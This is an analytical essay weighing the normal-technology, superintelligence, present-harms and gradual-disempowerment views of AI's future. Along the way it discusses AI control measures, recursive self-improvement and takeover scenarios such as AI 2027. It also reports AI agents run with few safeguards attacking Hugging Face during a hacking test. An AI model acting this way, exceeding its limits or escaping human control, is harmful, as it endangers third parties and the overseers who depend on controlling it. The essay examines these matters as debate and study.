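David (1990), in *The Dynamo & the Computer*, estimated that electricity's productivity gains came about forty years after the first power station. Electricity supplied about 5% of the power that drove factory machines in 1899 and half of it around 1920, when the gains began. David, an economic historian, compared electricity with computers because people were wondering why computers had done so little for productivity. He pointed out that only about twenty years had passed since the first microprocessor, about as long as an observer in 1900 would have had since the first power stations. American productivity growth picked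 up later in the 1990s. The IMF (2025) cites another economic historian, Nicholas Crafts, who found that steam's productivity gains also came late, only after 1830, partly because the industries that used steam were at first a small part of the economy.

An insurer that gives its clerks a chatbot without changing any procedures is like the owner who swapped one engine for another. If the analogy holds, we should expect small gains from AI for years, but they wouldn't show that large gains will never come.

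The length of the delay this time is much harder to predict. Damron's *Gains from factory electrification*, a study of individual manufacturers in North Carolina between 1905 and 1926, found that those who electrified raised their productivity and output relative to those who didn't. So part of the national delay may reflect how few factories had electrified. That part could be much shorter for AI, because an insurer can subscribe to a model in an afternoon, without waiting for a power line. The time needed to redesign the work might not shrink nearly as much.

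AI also differs from electricity in ways that could matter. A capable AI could help an insurer to redesign its claims department, whereas an electric motor couldn't advise a factory owner on where to put the machines. Second Thoughts suggests that AI might adapt itself to an existing job, so people wouldn't have to restructure the job around it. AI can also contribute to research, including research on AI. In *Generative AI at the Crossroads*, Baily, Byrne and colleagues (2025) ask whether generative AI is more like the light bulb, the dynamo or the microscope, and call its effect on the process of innovation a crucial open question. The light bulb raised productivity growth only until everyone had one, whereas a microscope helps scientists to discover other things. The history of electrified factories doesn't show how quickly a technology like the microscope pays off.

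*AI is Not Normal Technology* raises a more basic objection. Earlier technologies gave people better tools for acting on the world with their minds, while AI can do some of the thinking itself, so electricity may be the wrong comparison. It also argues that a change can be slow and still be unlike anything before it. That is true, but it doesn't refute the claim that AI will spread slowly. If diffusion takes thirty years, an economist who wants to predict office work in 2032 should expect modest changes, even if the world is very different by 2060.

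The core of Narayanan and Kapoor's thesis is that a long chain of causes connects an AI capability to its effects on society, and that people can influence every link. They call this "a very weak claim" and say that many readers find it almost tautological. Nearly everyone could accept it and still expect the chain to take five years. The claim that it will take decades is much stronger, and most of the support for it comes from the history of a few earlier technologies.

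### Why faster research might not bring the effects forward

Narayanan and Kapoor say that their argument holds "even if progress in AI methods can be arbitrarily sped up". Suppose, for illustration, that researchers need three years to develop a method that can settle insurance claims, companies need two more to build a product, the first insurers spend five years learning to use it, and the industry takes another twenty to adapt. The full effect would arrive after thirty years, or after about twenty-seven if AI did the research in a day.

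Research can't always advance without adoption, either. Much of the knowledge in an office is unwritten, including how staff handle an awkward customer or which rules they quietly ignore. Companies keep other useful knowledge secret, and privacy law protects still more. Developers often learn what their product lacks only after customers start using it, so slow adoption delays further improvements.

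Narayanan and Kapoor have also found that AI tends to speed up steps that earlier software had already made quick, while something else holds up the work. Air traffic control still runs on technology from the middle of the twentieth century, despite the enormous cost of not modernising it, and better software wouldn't by itself fix the institutions responsible. In legal disputes, AI can help both sides write more, but if each files twice as many documents, the court has more to read and may not reach a judgment any sooner.

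These points are convincing for AI that resembles today's. They weaken as AI becomes more general, because the arithmetic depends on a better method leaving the twenty years of adaptation unchanged. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that general methods can save later work. Large language models, for example, made it fairly trivial to build a translation app. They call this climbing a ladder of generality, but say it hasn't saved as much effort in applications where errors have serious consequences and developers can't easily simulate the real world.

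Strong AGI would save far more. It could interview the insurer's staff, write the software and teach the managers how to use it. A new insurer could also organise its work around AI from the start and take customers from the old ones. The new insurer would still need a licence, capital and customers who trusted it, and AI couldn't change insurance law on its own authority. Faster research would therefore help most where companies are short of skilled people, and least where laws, construction or slow experiments limit how fast things can change.

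### Power, intelligence and tools

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that what matters for society is power, which they define as "the ability to modify one's environment", and they think the superintelligence view measures the wrong thing. Modern people are nearly identical genetically to their distant ancestors but have far more control over the world. Our brains didn't improve much, so the difference must come from technology, including accumulated knowledge passed down through generations.

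They conclude that biology doesn't fix the limit of human ability, and that AI is one more tool that raises it. When an insurer's fraud investigators get a better model, they become better at finding fraud. On this view, it is fair to compare the new model with investigators who are using it, but not with investigators who have only a notebook. Narayanan still defends this argument. He discussed his view of AI on *Intelligence Isn't Power* (2026), an episode of The Ezra Klein Show, and a few months earlier he ended a keynote talk with a vision of human and AI "co-superintelligence".

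Narayanan and Kapoor argue that most tasks aren't like chess. The slides give three reasons why people fall short at a task. At chess, they can't compute enough moves, so a fast machine beats them easily. In writing, the limits are intrinsic to the task. In medical research, people lack knowledge. A machine that reasoned perfectly about a new drug would still have to learn what the drug does in patients, who would take as long to recover or fall ill as they do now.

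The history shows that intelligence isn't enough for power, but it doesn't show that intelligence matters little, because people invented their tools by thinking. *AI is Not Normal Technology* points out that the most powerful people make up for the limits of their intelligence by hiring physicists. A laboratory with a million tireless AI researchers could probably design useful tools faster than one without them, even if it still had to wait for trials.

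The speed and number of AI systems may matter even if no AI ever has an idea that a brilliant person couldn't have had. Alexander and his colleagues argue that, if superintelligence were impossible, society would still have to deal with machines as capable as its most brilliant people, running many times faster and available in any number. Second Thoughts considers such possibilities plausible but speculative, because the world may already have enough Nobel-level scientists to find most of the ideas that are ready to be found.

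The comparison with people who use AI also depends on the AI doing what they want. An AI's abilities add to human power only while people control it, just as a brilliant treasurer benefits a company only while the treasurer isn't embezzling. Narayanan and Kapoor argue separately that people can keep control. They recommend audits, constant monitoring, automatic cut-offs and strict limits on what each system may access, and say in the guide that control doesn't seem particularly hard. Alexander and his colleagues agree that such measures are valuable while AI is close to human level, but doubt that they would work against something much more capable. The argument about power can't settle that disagreement, because human control is one of its premises.

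### Whether superintelligence is a coherent idea

In the guide, Narayanan and Kapoor describe superintelligence as either incoherent or impossible, depending on the definition. They consider it incoherent to rank animals, humans and future AI by intelligence, because intelligence isn't well defined across species and can't be measured on a single scale. They also see no useful sense in which AI could be more intelligent than people who use AI. If superintelligence instead means AI that is vastly better than skilled people at most real tasks, they think it is probably impossible, because chance limits both people and machines in forecasting and many other tasks.

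Alexander and his colleagues answer the charge that superintelligence is incoherent by comparing intelligence to size. They cite a joke from a 2017 paper by Ben Garfinkel and others, *On the Impossibility of Super-Sized Machines*, which uses the usual objections to superintelligence to argue that no machine could ever be larger than a human. The mock argument is that size has no single scale, since it is unclear whether a snake 40 feet long and six inches wide is larger than a person, and a hot air balloon might have negative size if we go by weight. It adds that machines may only ever add to human size, because a person standing on a train is in some sense larger than the train alone. A jumbo jet is still obviously larger than a human, and Alexander and his colleagues think similar comparisons hold for intelligence. They say that nobody can tell whether Mozart was smarter than Einstein,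 but Mozart was certainly smarter than a tree shrew, and anyone who ignored this would make terrible predictions about Mozart and the shrew.

This is a good reply to the complaint about scales, because a concept can have many unclear cases and still have some clear ones. The usual definition of superintelligence also doesn't need a scale of intelligence. To check whether an AI met it, people would compare the AI with the best chip designers, the best tax lawyers, and so on. However, the jumbo jet analogy shows only that the idea makes sense. Nobody knew how large a flying machine could be until aircraft designers built one, and the analogy gives no reason to think that AI can get so far ahead of people.

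The claim about people with AI's help is harder to assess because, as *AI is Not Normal Technology* argues, it is nearly true by definition. Whatever AI learns to do, someone who uses it can do as well. The claim can therefore hold even when the person contributes little, as happened in chess. After losing to a computer in 1997, the world champion Garry Kasparov promoted teams of one human and one computer, and argued for years that they beat the strongest computers. By about 2013, according to the same essay, the human had become useless. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that a chess player in such a team can now do little better than defer to the machine. The team is still as strong as the computer, but nobody would pay the human for the quality of the moves. Predictions about jobs therefore depend more on what people still contribute than on whether people with AI can match AI.

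Whether superintelligence is impossible is an empirical question, and the evidence since April 2025 has gone somewhat against Narayanan and Kapoor. They expected AI to far outperform people at relatively few real-world tasks, but mathematics seems to have had plenty of room for improvement. *AI is Not Normal Technology* cites novel proofs by AI on problems that people had worked on for years, and an OpenAI model that disproved a central conjecture in discrete geometry. However, mathematicians can check a proof without waiting to see how patients or voters respond, so these successes are weaker evidence about medicine or economic policy. Alexander's side has the stronger argument about coherence. AI could still come to far outperform people at nearly everything, but in some of the tasks where this would matter most, it must wait for real-world results.

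### What lies beyond their horizon

Narayanan and Kapoor won't describe the world of 2035 or 2045, partly because they think people will decide how it turns out. Laws, elections and business decisions could lead to radically different futures, and they accept that one of these could resemble *AI 2027*. They also think AI's social effects are harder to foresee than its technical progress. Even if capabilities stopped improving, they write, AI's effects on society in three to five years would be "anyone's guess". The popularity of AI companions, for example, surprised most observers. Narayanan and Kapoor note that Kokotajlo's 2021 predictions were accurate about the technology but mostly wrong about society, as he conceded to one of the two.

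Their other reason is that some things are too far ahead to be worth planning for. At the start of the Industrial Revolution, they say, it would have been useful to think about what an industrial world would be like, but futile to try to predict electricity or computers. Likewise, they describe a world with much more advanced AI without claiming that progress will stop there, but they think people will be better able to see what comes next once that world arrives.

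Narayanan and Kapoor give no date for this horizon. Alexander and his colleagues guess from the analogy that it might be 50 to 100 years away, since electrification came roughly that long after industrialisation. They think transformative AI will arrive much sooner. Even if it didn't, they would want people to prepare now, and they point to the federal debt and antibiotic-resistant bacteria as problems that earlier generations left too late. The legal scholarship journal Jotwell draws the opposite lesson from Narayanan and Kapoor's essay, arguing that laws meant to prevent AGI catastrophes would be premature because they would aim at the wrong targets.

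The Industrial Revolution is a helpful comparison only if the next great change is also far away. Narayanan and Kapoor say they see no need to look further ahead because they reject a rapid takeoff in AI capabilities. Someone who gives such a takeoff a 30% chance by 2035 has no reason to share their horizon. Their view also implies that most of AI's transformation of the economy will still lie ahead in 2035, since they expect it to take decades. They could put a probability on that without writing a scenario, but their essay describes what they regard as the median outcome without giving any probabilities.

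Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge in a note to their guide that their whole thesis might be wrong, and that this is more likely if someone achieves recursive self-improvement. They still expect that faster research wouldn't change much. In the interview with O'Reilly, Narayanan said that recursive self-improvement wouldn't be an exception to the historical pattern, because AI can't remove obstacles in the outside world by improving its own design. These positions are compatible, since someone can expect the pattern to hold and still be less sure of it if AI starts improving itself. Narayanan and Kapoor also say that if they are wrong, they will probably be wrong about nearly everything, because the parts of their view depend on one another.

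By mid-2026 Narayanan was giving more prominence to the possibility of a discontinuity. Narayanan (2026), in *What will be left for us to work on?*, told an AI research conference that the normal technology framework was correct and useful "unless and until" one came, for example through recursive self-improvement. He said people should take the possibility seriously, but that no laboratory milestone would suddenly put everyone out of work. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* says AI has not yet reached recursive self-improvement, but could do so sooner than most institutions are prepared for.

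In November, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) announced a research organisation called STABL in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*. They wrote that society needs evidence about the prospects of recursive self-improvement as well as how fast AI spreads and what slows it down. They still expect human and organisational change to set the pace.

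## The case for starting from harms that already exist

The superintelligence view and the normal technology view are both mainly about the future. People who hold the present-harms view would first check whether the insurer's claims-reading program wrongly turns down more claims from some neighbourhoods than from others, and whether software now times the clerks' breaks.

In December 2025 the magazine Noema published a forceful statement of this view by James O'Sullivan, who lectures in digital humanities at University College Cork. In *The Politics Of Superintelligence*, O'Sullivan makes three arguments that people often run together:

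- Researchers can observe present harms, while superintelligence is hypothetical.
- Talk of superintelligence draws the public and regulators away from present harms.
- Such talk helps the companies that say they are building superintelligence.

Each of these claims could be true without the others. For example, a company could profit from talk of extinction even if the talk distracted nobody.

### What documented harms can show

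O'Sullivan describes Amazon warehouses where handheld devices calculate workers' routes, monitor their bathroom breaks and automatically fire people who fall behind. He also describes content moderators, mostly in poorer countries, who suffer psychological trauma from spending their days looking at child abuse and violence to train AI filters. An investigator can interview these workers, find out which practice hurts them, and check whether they are better off after the employer changes it, but can't do this for a machine that doesn't exist yet.

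In the spring of 2026, during the war with Iran, an intelligence report warned that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme. CNN's *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026) revealed that the report was false and that AI had helped to write it. An analyst had used a chatbot, which invented the cargo. US military planes had already taken off to support an armed boarding when officials looked into the report and cancelled the operation. Branko Marcetic made this his leading example in Jacobin's *AI Destruction Isn't Hypothetical. It's Already Here* (2026). He argues that the AI didn't need to be smarter than anyone to be dangerous, because it made mistakes and people trusted it.

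The false report and the planes are facts, but Marcetic's case depends partly on a hypothetical war between the United States and China, which he says could turn nuclear and threaten the survival of the species. That is reasonable, since people should worry about near misses. But it means he can't dismiss a danger merely because it is hypothetical, and he doesn't try to, since he thinks people should worry about superintelligence as well.

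Cases like these show how a harm happens, but they don't show how common it is or how much of it AI caused. Human analysts also write false reports, so to learn whether chatbots have made military intelligence worse, researchers would have to compare error rates with and without them.

Documented harms are also an incomplete guide to the next few years. A list from 2021 would have contained almost nothing about students having chatbots write their essays, because ChatGPT came out in late 2022. Marcetic reports that by September 2026, 95% of college students were using AI with their assignments. The warehouses are good evidence of how some managers will use AI in offices in 2032, but they can't show how much of the managers' own work AI will be able to do.

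Some supporters of the present-harms view reply that predictions that far ahead are too unreliable to plan around, as Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues argued in a 2023 essay for the same magazine. They also argued that people would see a rogue superintelligence coming. Before AI could do without humans, somebody would have to automate mining, shipping, power stations and chip factories, and people could intervene at each step. This is a good reason to doubt that extinction could come without warning. But warnings help only if people notice them and choose to act. In *AI 2027*, officials see the robot factories being built and approve them, because the AI seems loyal and they want to stay ahead of China.

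### The exchange of September 2026

On 8 September 2026 the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and accused AI companies of "gambling with our lives". He wrote on X that the people building AI earnestly believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and that this was "not a marketing stunt". *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads the Anthropic team that studies how to make AI do what people intend, replied that Coxon was correct. Hubinger put the chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade at more than 10%, and said the company did not yet have a plan for keeping a superintelligence aligned with human wishes. Samuel Marks, another Anthropic researcher, added that senior employees were generally the most concerned.

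Researchers had left AI companies with similar warnings before. This time, according to Nolan (2026) in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*, important people who still worked at the company agreed in public. *The AI extinction warning that split Silicon Valley* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Coxon's post passed 150 million views within days. Scientists at OpenAI supported him, while a senior Pentagon official dismissed the warning as a "doom loop".

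Hubinger also said he thought the risk from present models was low, TheWrap reported. He was worried about a superintelligence that might arise from recursive self-improvement. He and his critics therefore disagreed about what might come next and whether it deserved so much attention, not about whether the chatbots on sale that September could kill everyone.

Many of the critics answered that people should worry about what AI companies were already doing. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus accepted that Coxon was a credible witness to what people inside the companies believed. But in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans* (2026), he wrote that he had never seen a convincing explanation of how a superintelligence would kill every human, and that AI was already causing harm. In *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, the science writer Philip Ball called extinction a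 story that the AI industry had imposed.

The computer scientist Cal Newport gave the most technical answer in *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, published the day after Coxon resigned. He explained that the fears centre on AI agents, which are ordinary programs that prompt a large language model for the next step, carry it out, and repeat. Millions of programmers use agents without serious trouble. Newport thinks the danger comes from a narrow kind of agent that a company equips with hacking tools, strips of most safeguards and leaves running unsupervised for days. He said companies could simply stop building these.

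A day later, Newport gave an example in *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm* (2026). That summer, OpenAI had run many such agents to try to do well on a hacking test, which led to attacks on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. He called the experiments negligent and compared them to sending a fleet of experimental self-driving cars onto a motorway in the hope that one would avoid crashing for long enough to win a navigation contest.

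People on both sides can use the Hugging Face attacks as evidence. Newport attributes them to careless engineering that better safety rules would have prevented. Someone who fears superintelligence can point to the same attacks as an early case of AI doing damage its developers didn't intend, and expect worse from more capable agents. Both explanations fit what happened, but they lead to different predictions about 2030.

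### Whether the argument requires superintelligence to be impossible

Newport says flatly that Anthropic and OpenAI cannot create superintelligence. He says that nobody knows how to build such a machine or whether one is possible, and that larger language models won't be nearly enough. If he is right, it is easy to argue that governments should concentrate on present harms, but progress in AI could prove him wrong.

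The case for putting present harms first need not depend on whether superintelligence arrives. Marcetic calls the debate over superintelligence largely beside the point because AI is already doing immense harm. O'Sullivan wants workers to help decide how employers use algorithms, and citizens' assemblies to decide whether a city may use facial recognition. He says neither proposal depends on superintelligence arriving. Newport thinks believing in superintelligence does harm even if the belief is false, because people who think humanity's fate depends on winning a race care less about the damage they do on the way.

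However, the argument about priorities needs a claim about how likely the larger danger is, or about how much anyone can reduce it. Suppose a government can afford one more team of AI specialists. If Hubinger's estimate of more than 10% is right, the possible loss is so large that ministers would need a strong reason to send the team to inspect warehouse software instead. They could argue that the true probability is far lower, or that the team would achieve much more in the warehouses.

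Richards and colleagues argued that the probability of AI causing human extinction is very low. They compared the focus on extinction to Pascal's wager, the argument that people should believe in God, however unlikely his existence, because hell would be infinitely bad. They pointed out that governments spend relatively little on stopping asteroids, which could also wipe out humanity, because a large strike is so improbable. These comparisons work well for a chance of one in a million, but not for one in ten. Most people would expect a government to act if astronomers announced a 10% chance of a catastrophic strike within the decade.

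O'Sullivan's case depends more on what governments can achieve. They already know how to limit surveillance at work or pay for the care of traumatised moderators, and they could start now. Hubinger, by contrast, admitted that his company has no plan for controlling superintelligence. That makes the problem look more urgent, but it also makes it harder to say what an extra team of officials would do about it. Even a reader who takes Hubinger's estimate seriously could reasonably send the team to the warehouses if nobody could suggest useful work for it on superintelligence.

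### Whether the warnings help AI companies

Lee Vinsel of Virginia Tech coined the word "criti-hype" for criticism that feeds on hype and adds to it. In Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026), the writer Richard Seymour applied it to the September warnings. On this view, a product that could destroy humanity must be extraordinarily powerful, so a warning about it is also a reason to invest. O'Sullivan adds that executives who give such warnings cast themselves as humanity's reluctant guardians, which makes it seem natural to leave the decisions to them. According to Tech Policy Lab's *AI companies distracting with fear-mongering, Faculty Associate says* (2026), Emily Bender, one of the researchers who answered the 2023 pause letter, had told the BBC in May that the companies' alarms were part of a "pattern of unsubstantiated claims of power".

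The critics disagree about how the companies benefit. O'Sullivan thinks that acting as guardians helps them avoid regulation. David Sacks, a venture capitalist who advises the President on AI, thinks they want regulation. A reporter on TPT explained that he accuses them of "regulatory capture", which usually means that a company shapes the rules in its own favour, for instance so that smaller competitors can't afford to follow them. Both could be partly right, since a company might welcome a licence requirement and fight a law that made it pay for damage. But if supporting regulation and opposing it both count as signs of self-interest, it is hard to see how a company could show that it was sincere.

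Coxon is a poor example of a financial motive. He left about two months before he would have owned his shares in Anthropic, according to Constantin, and said he no longer had anything to gain from raising its value. Hubinger and Marks still worked there, and the company was weeks away from a share sale that could value it at $2 trillion, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026). Even so, Seymour doesn't doubt that Coxon and Hubinger believe what they say. His argument doesn't depend on them lying, because a sincere belief can still be good for business.

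It is less clear that the warnings have brought in much money. Marcus thinks a decade of them has made the leading AI companies richer and more powerful, and says investors put in billions more every time. But *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025), a philosophical analysis, offers a simpler explanation. ChatGPT impressed people, which attracted investment, and the faster development that followed made more people afraid. On that account, fear and investment rose together because ChatGPT led to both. A good test would compare companies with similar models and see whether those that warn most about extinction raise more money.

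The warnings may be true even if they are profitable. Good made the argument for an intelligence explosion in 1965, before any AI company could profit from it. A financial interest is a good reason to look for evidence from people who don't share it and to ask the company for data that outsiders can check, but it isn't evidence of how likely extinction is.

### Whether the warnings distract people and governments

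The charge of distraction became common in 2023, when a *Nature* editorial told readers to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". The philosophical article *Big bang, low bar* quotes that editorial as an example of critics who want to set the subject aside. O'Sullivan supports the charge with examples from regulation. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI mentioned civil rights and labour, but put its toughest obligations on the developers of very large models. The British government set up a Frontier AI Taskforce to study extreme risks. Even the European Union's AI Act has a section on risks from the most general models, though O'Sullivan accepts that the Act does try to regulate present harms.

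These examples show that governments worked on future systems, but not that they would otherwise have done more for warehouse workers. Governments might have neglected those workers anyway, because employers lobby hard against labour rules. President Trump revoked Biden's entire order in January 2025, including its sections on civil rights and labour. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* accepts a narrower version of the charge, that executives who resist regulation and offer to regulate themselves could well draw attention away from present harms.

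Richards and colleagues explain how distraction could happen even if nobody intended it. Legislatures can pass only so many laws a year, and researchers can study only so many problems. A rule written for one danger can also make another worse. For example, a government that feared a runaway AI might stop companies from publishing their models, which would make it harder for outsiders to check those models for bias and for small firms to compete with large ones. This is more convincing than a general complaint about attention because it involves a particular rule and particular people who would be hurt by it.

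In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) directly tested one part of the claim, that reading about extinction makes people care less about present harms. They ran three online survey experiments between February and June 2024, the first with 3,000 Americans, the second with 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third with 4,800 Americans. Participants read five news headlines, each with a short introduction, about AI as a threat to human existence, its immediate risks or its benefits, while a control group read none. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in one newspaper style so that differences in tone wouldn't affect the answers.

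Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various harms, how likely the harms were within ten years, and how large the impact would be. The table shows the effect of the extinction headlines on these ratings. A p-value is the chance of getting an effect at least that large if the headlines made no difference, and researchers usually look for a value below 0.05. Hoes and Gilardi tested dozens of hypotheses, so some low p-values are likely to occur by chance, and the adjusted p-values are the ones to rely on.

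| What people rated | Experiment | Scale | Change in rating | Adjusted p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | 1 | 1–5 | +0.28 | below 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | 1 | 1–5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Impact of immediate harm | 2 | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
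| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | 2 | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |

The extinction headlines made people somewhat more worried about extinction. They don't seem to have distracted people from immediate harms, since six of the seven ratings for those harms rose, though mostly by amounts that could be chance. The seventh fell by 0.42 points in the second experiment, narrowly missing statistical significance, but the larger third experiment didn't show the same fall. Whichever headlines people read, they thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and more likely to do so.

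This is good evidence that a few frightening headlines don't push present harms out of people's minds. The article's title slightly overstates the results, because Hoes and Gilardi found no consistent sign of distraction but didn't show that there is none. They also tested five headlines in a single sitting, whereas O'Sullivan is complaining about years of coverage. Ratings also let a person give both dangers nine out of ten, while a minister with only one team to assign has to choose between them.

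The public doesn't seem to have forgotten present harms either. Until Coxon resigned, much of the American backlash against AI was about lost jobs, deepfakes, power bills and data centres, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026). By then Bostrom's book had been out for twelve years, and the heads of the leading AI companies had signed the statement on extinction more than three years earlier.

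O'Sullivan's complaint, though, is largely about legislators' time and research money, which are not the same as public concern. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) notes that the experiments leave open what happens to political agendas, funding, expertise and regulators' attention. Senator Bernie Sanders, for example, hosted a panel on AI's "existential threat" in the spring of 2026, which Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna criticised in an episode of their podcast, *Bernie Goes Down the X-Risk Rabbithole* (2026). After Coxon's post, Sanders invited senators to a briefing on AI's "extraordinary dangers". A senator who attends can't use that afternoon to work on warehouse software, but might otherwise have spent it on farm subsidies, or might come away more interested in regulating all kinds of AI.

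Research funding raises the same problem. Marcus estimates that people who warn of extinction have raised perhaps close to a billion dollars. But many of their donors gave because they feared extinction, and might never have funded a study of content moderators. O'Sullivan's argument that young researchers follow money and prestige to superintelligence is stronger, because each researcher can have only one career. Measuring how much either effect matters would require tracking grants, new researchers' choice of subject and the hours legislative committees spend on each kind of harm, before and after a surge of alarm like the one in September 2026.

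## The case for studying advanced AI short of superintelligence

AI more capable than today's warehouse software could change society enormously, even if it doesn't far exceed everyone at everything. People who hold the fourth view think AI in this middle range deserves the most study, because it could arrive before superintelligence or without it.

Suppose that by 2035 an insurer can buy AI that settles claims, plans budgets and supervises other AI about as well as good human staff, for much less money. The AI does what the insurer tells it, and it is no better at science than a leading scientist. If most employers can buy the same thing, most office workers lose their wages, the government loses the tax on those wages, and the clerks' union has no employed members left to strike. An analyst who studied only today's products could miss these effects, and so could one who thought mainly about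 a machine seizing power.

### Why institutions serve people

Governments and markets give most people at least some of what they want. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) offers two explanations. People influence institutions deliberately when they vote, boycott a company or go on strike. They also influence institutions without trying, because no economy or state has ever been able to run without human work. The paper argues that this second influence may matter more, and that people overlook it because nobody has seen a society without it.

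A café has a reason to make coffee people like because its customers have money, and they have money mainly because employers need their work. In the United States, pay for labour has stayed at around 60% of national output for over a century, and consumer spending makes up about 70% of output. If AI did most of the work, most of the money would stop going to workers, and companies would have less reason to make what former workers want. Earlier machines didn't have this effect because they took over narrow tasks. Someone using a calculator still has to decide which sums are worth doing, but AI may make that decision as well as do the arithmetic.

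People could lose their influence without anyone planning it. An insurer that has a manager approve every decision may lose customers to a rival that lets AI decide. Young people who expect AI to take over claims work won't train for it, so employers have fewer good human applicants and more reason to buy AI. This can happen even if every AI system follows its owner's instructions. In *AI 2027*, the danger comes from an AI whose goals differ from its makers', but Kulveit and colleagues argue that people could lose their influence even if every company solved that problem.

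### A state that no longer depends on wages

The argument is clearest for a government that has always been funded by taxes on its citizens' work. Suppose a new school costs $10 million, and its pupils will later pay $15 million more in tax than they would have without it. Even a finance minister who doesn't care about children will build it. If AI does the jobs those pupils would have had, and the extra tax falls to $1 million, a minister will build the school only if they value education for its own sake or fear the voters.

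Kulveit and colleagues think this kind of calculation helped create modern states. They draw on the historical sociologist Charles Tilly, who argued that rulers became more responsive to their people because they relied on their taxes, labour and soldiers. In South Korea and Taiwan, autocratic governments invested in education because they needed educated workers. Kulveit and colleagues consider this investment a substantial reason why both countries became democracies two generations later. They also describe "rentier states", whose governments are funded largely by income such as oil revenue. These governments depend less on ordinary citizens and can use the money to keep the army and the elite loyal.

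A government needs its people to serve as police officers and soldiers as well as to pay taxes. Police officers and soldiers can refuse an order to fire on a crowd, but autonomous weapons might not. AI surveillance could also help a government find the organisers of a protest before the protest began. Officials, judges and lawyers use their own judgement when they apply the law. If AI drafted and interpreted most legislation, the law could become so complicated that citizens would need AI to understand it.

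In what the paper calls relative disempowerment, people might be richer and safer than they are today, with efficient public services, yet have little say over what their government does, even if elections continue. Absolute disempowerment is much worse because people can no longer secure basic needs or freedoms. For example, companies run by AI might outbid them for land and energy.

The history supports the claim that governments treat people better when they need them, but it doesn't show that governments treat them worse once that need goes away. Norway was a democracy long before it found oil in 1969, and it still is. Governments also spend heavily on pensioners, who have mostly stopped working but vote in large numbers. Both cases are imperfect tests, because Norwegians still work and pay income tax, and pensioners have working children who would object if the state abandoned their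 parents. But they suggest that established democratic institutions could protect people for some time after the economic reason to do so weakened.

Taxing the profits from AI to pay everyone an income would keep the former clerks fed, but Kulveit and colleagues warn that the clerks would then depend on a government that no longer needed their taxes. People could instead own shares in AI companies, but the paper cites Beren Millidge's reply that English landowners started the Industrial Revolution with most of the wealth and still lost power to entrepreneurs.

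*Gradual Disempowerment* proposes remedies such as measuring how many important decisions AI makes, requiring human oversight of some of them, and building AI delegates that argue for people's interests. It describes limits on AI mostly as stopgaps, because a country that gives up growth to keep people in charge may fall behind one that doesn't. It also says that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping the process. This may be too pessimistic about the early stages. While governments still need workers, workers can strike for stronger rights, and the courts and armies needed to defend those rights are still made up of people. If the paper is right about how people lose influence, reforms will be much easier to win before AI replaces most workers than afterwards.

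### One decisive event or many smaller ones

Even AI that left most people in work could do great damage if enough things went wrong together. In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, Kasirzadeh (2024) distinguishes two ways AI could end or permanently cripple human civilisation. Under the decisive hypothesis, the catastrophe is abrupt, such as a superintelligence taking over the world's resources to pursue its goal. Under the accumulative hypothesis, AI causes many smaller disruptions that gradually weaken society until it collapses permanently after a shock it could once have survived.

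The two hypotheses differ in where the trouble starts and how it spreads. A single superintelligence could reach every important system quickly, and nothing would resist it effectively. In the accumulative case, many different AI systems each damage one part of society, and the damage adds up. For example, deepfakes make people doubt the news, so they ignore an official warning about a cyberattack, and the attack does more harm.

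Kasirzadeh illustrates this with a story set in 2040. Propaganda written for each individual has ruined public debate, hackers can break into household devices, and governments watch nearly everyone. Automation has eliminated almost 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, and political resistance has kept basic income payments too small. Then an AI-driven cyberattack cuts off electricity on three continents. Markets crash and people riot. Governments that no longer trust one another can't organise a response, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

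One objection is that civilisations have collapsed before without ending humanity. Kasirzadeh replies that the modern world is far more connected, and points to how quickly COVID-19 disrupted economies everywhere. The pandemic is good evidence that a shock can spread around the world, but weaker evidence that the damage would be permanent, since trade and travel recovered. Kasirzadeh gives no probability for the collapse, and recommends computer simulations to test how disruptions would interact.

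The accumulative hypothesis makes present harms relevant to people who worry mainly about extinction. A rule that makes household devices harder to hack protects their owners now and removes one of the weaknesses in the 2040 story. The two kinds of risk still need different institutions. Kasirzadeh recommends central controls on the most advanced AI, similar to those on nuclear weapons, and many separate bodies that watch particular sectors and share what they find, as financial regulators do to spot trouble spreading between banks.

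Kasirzadeh's scenario ends in collapse, whereas in *Gradual Disempowerment* the state could be orderly and prosperous while its citizens lost their influence. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) combines the two ideas. It takes its definition of gradual loss of control from the accumulative hypothesis, then traces a path in which employers adopt AI widely and people lose their jobs and can no longer afford to live. Much of the protection would have to come late in that chain, through decisions about how society uses AI and how people without work meet their needs.

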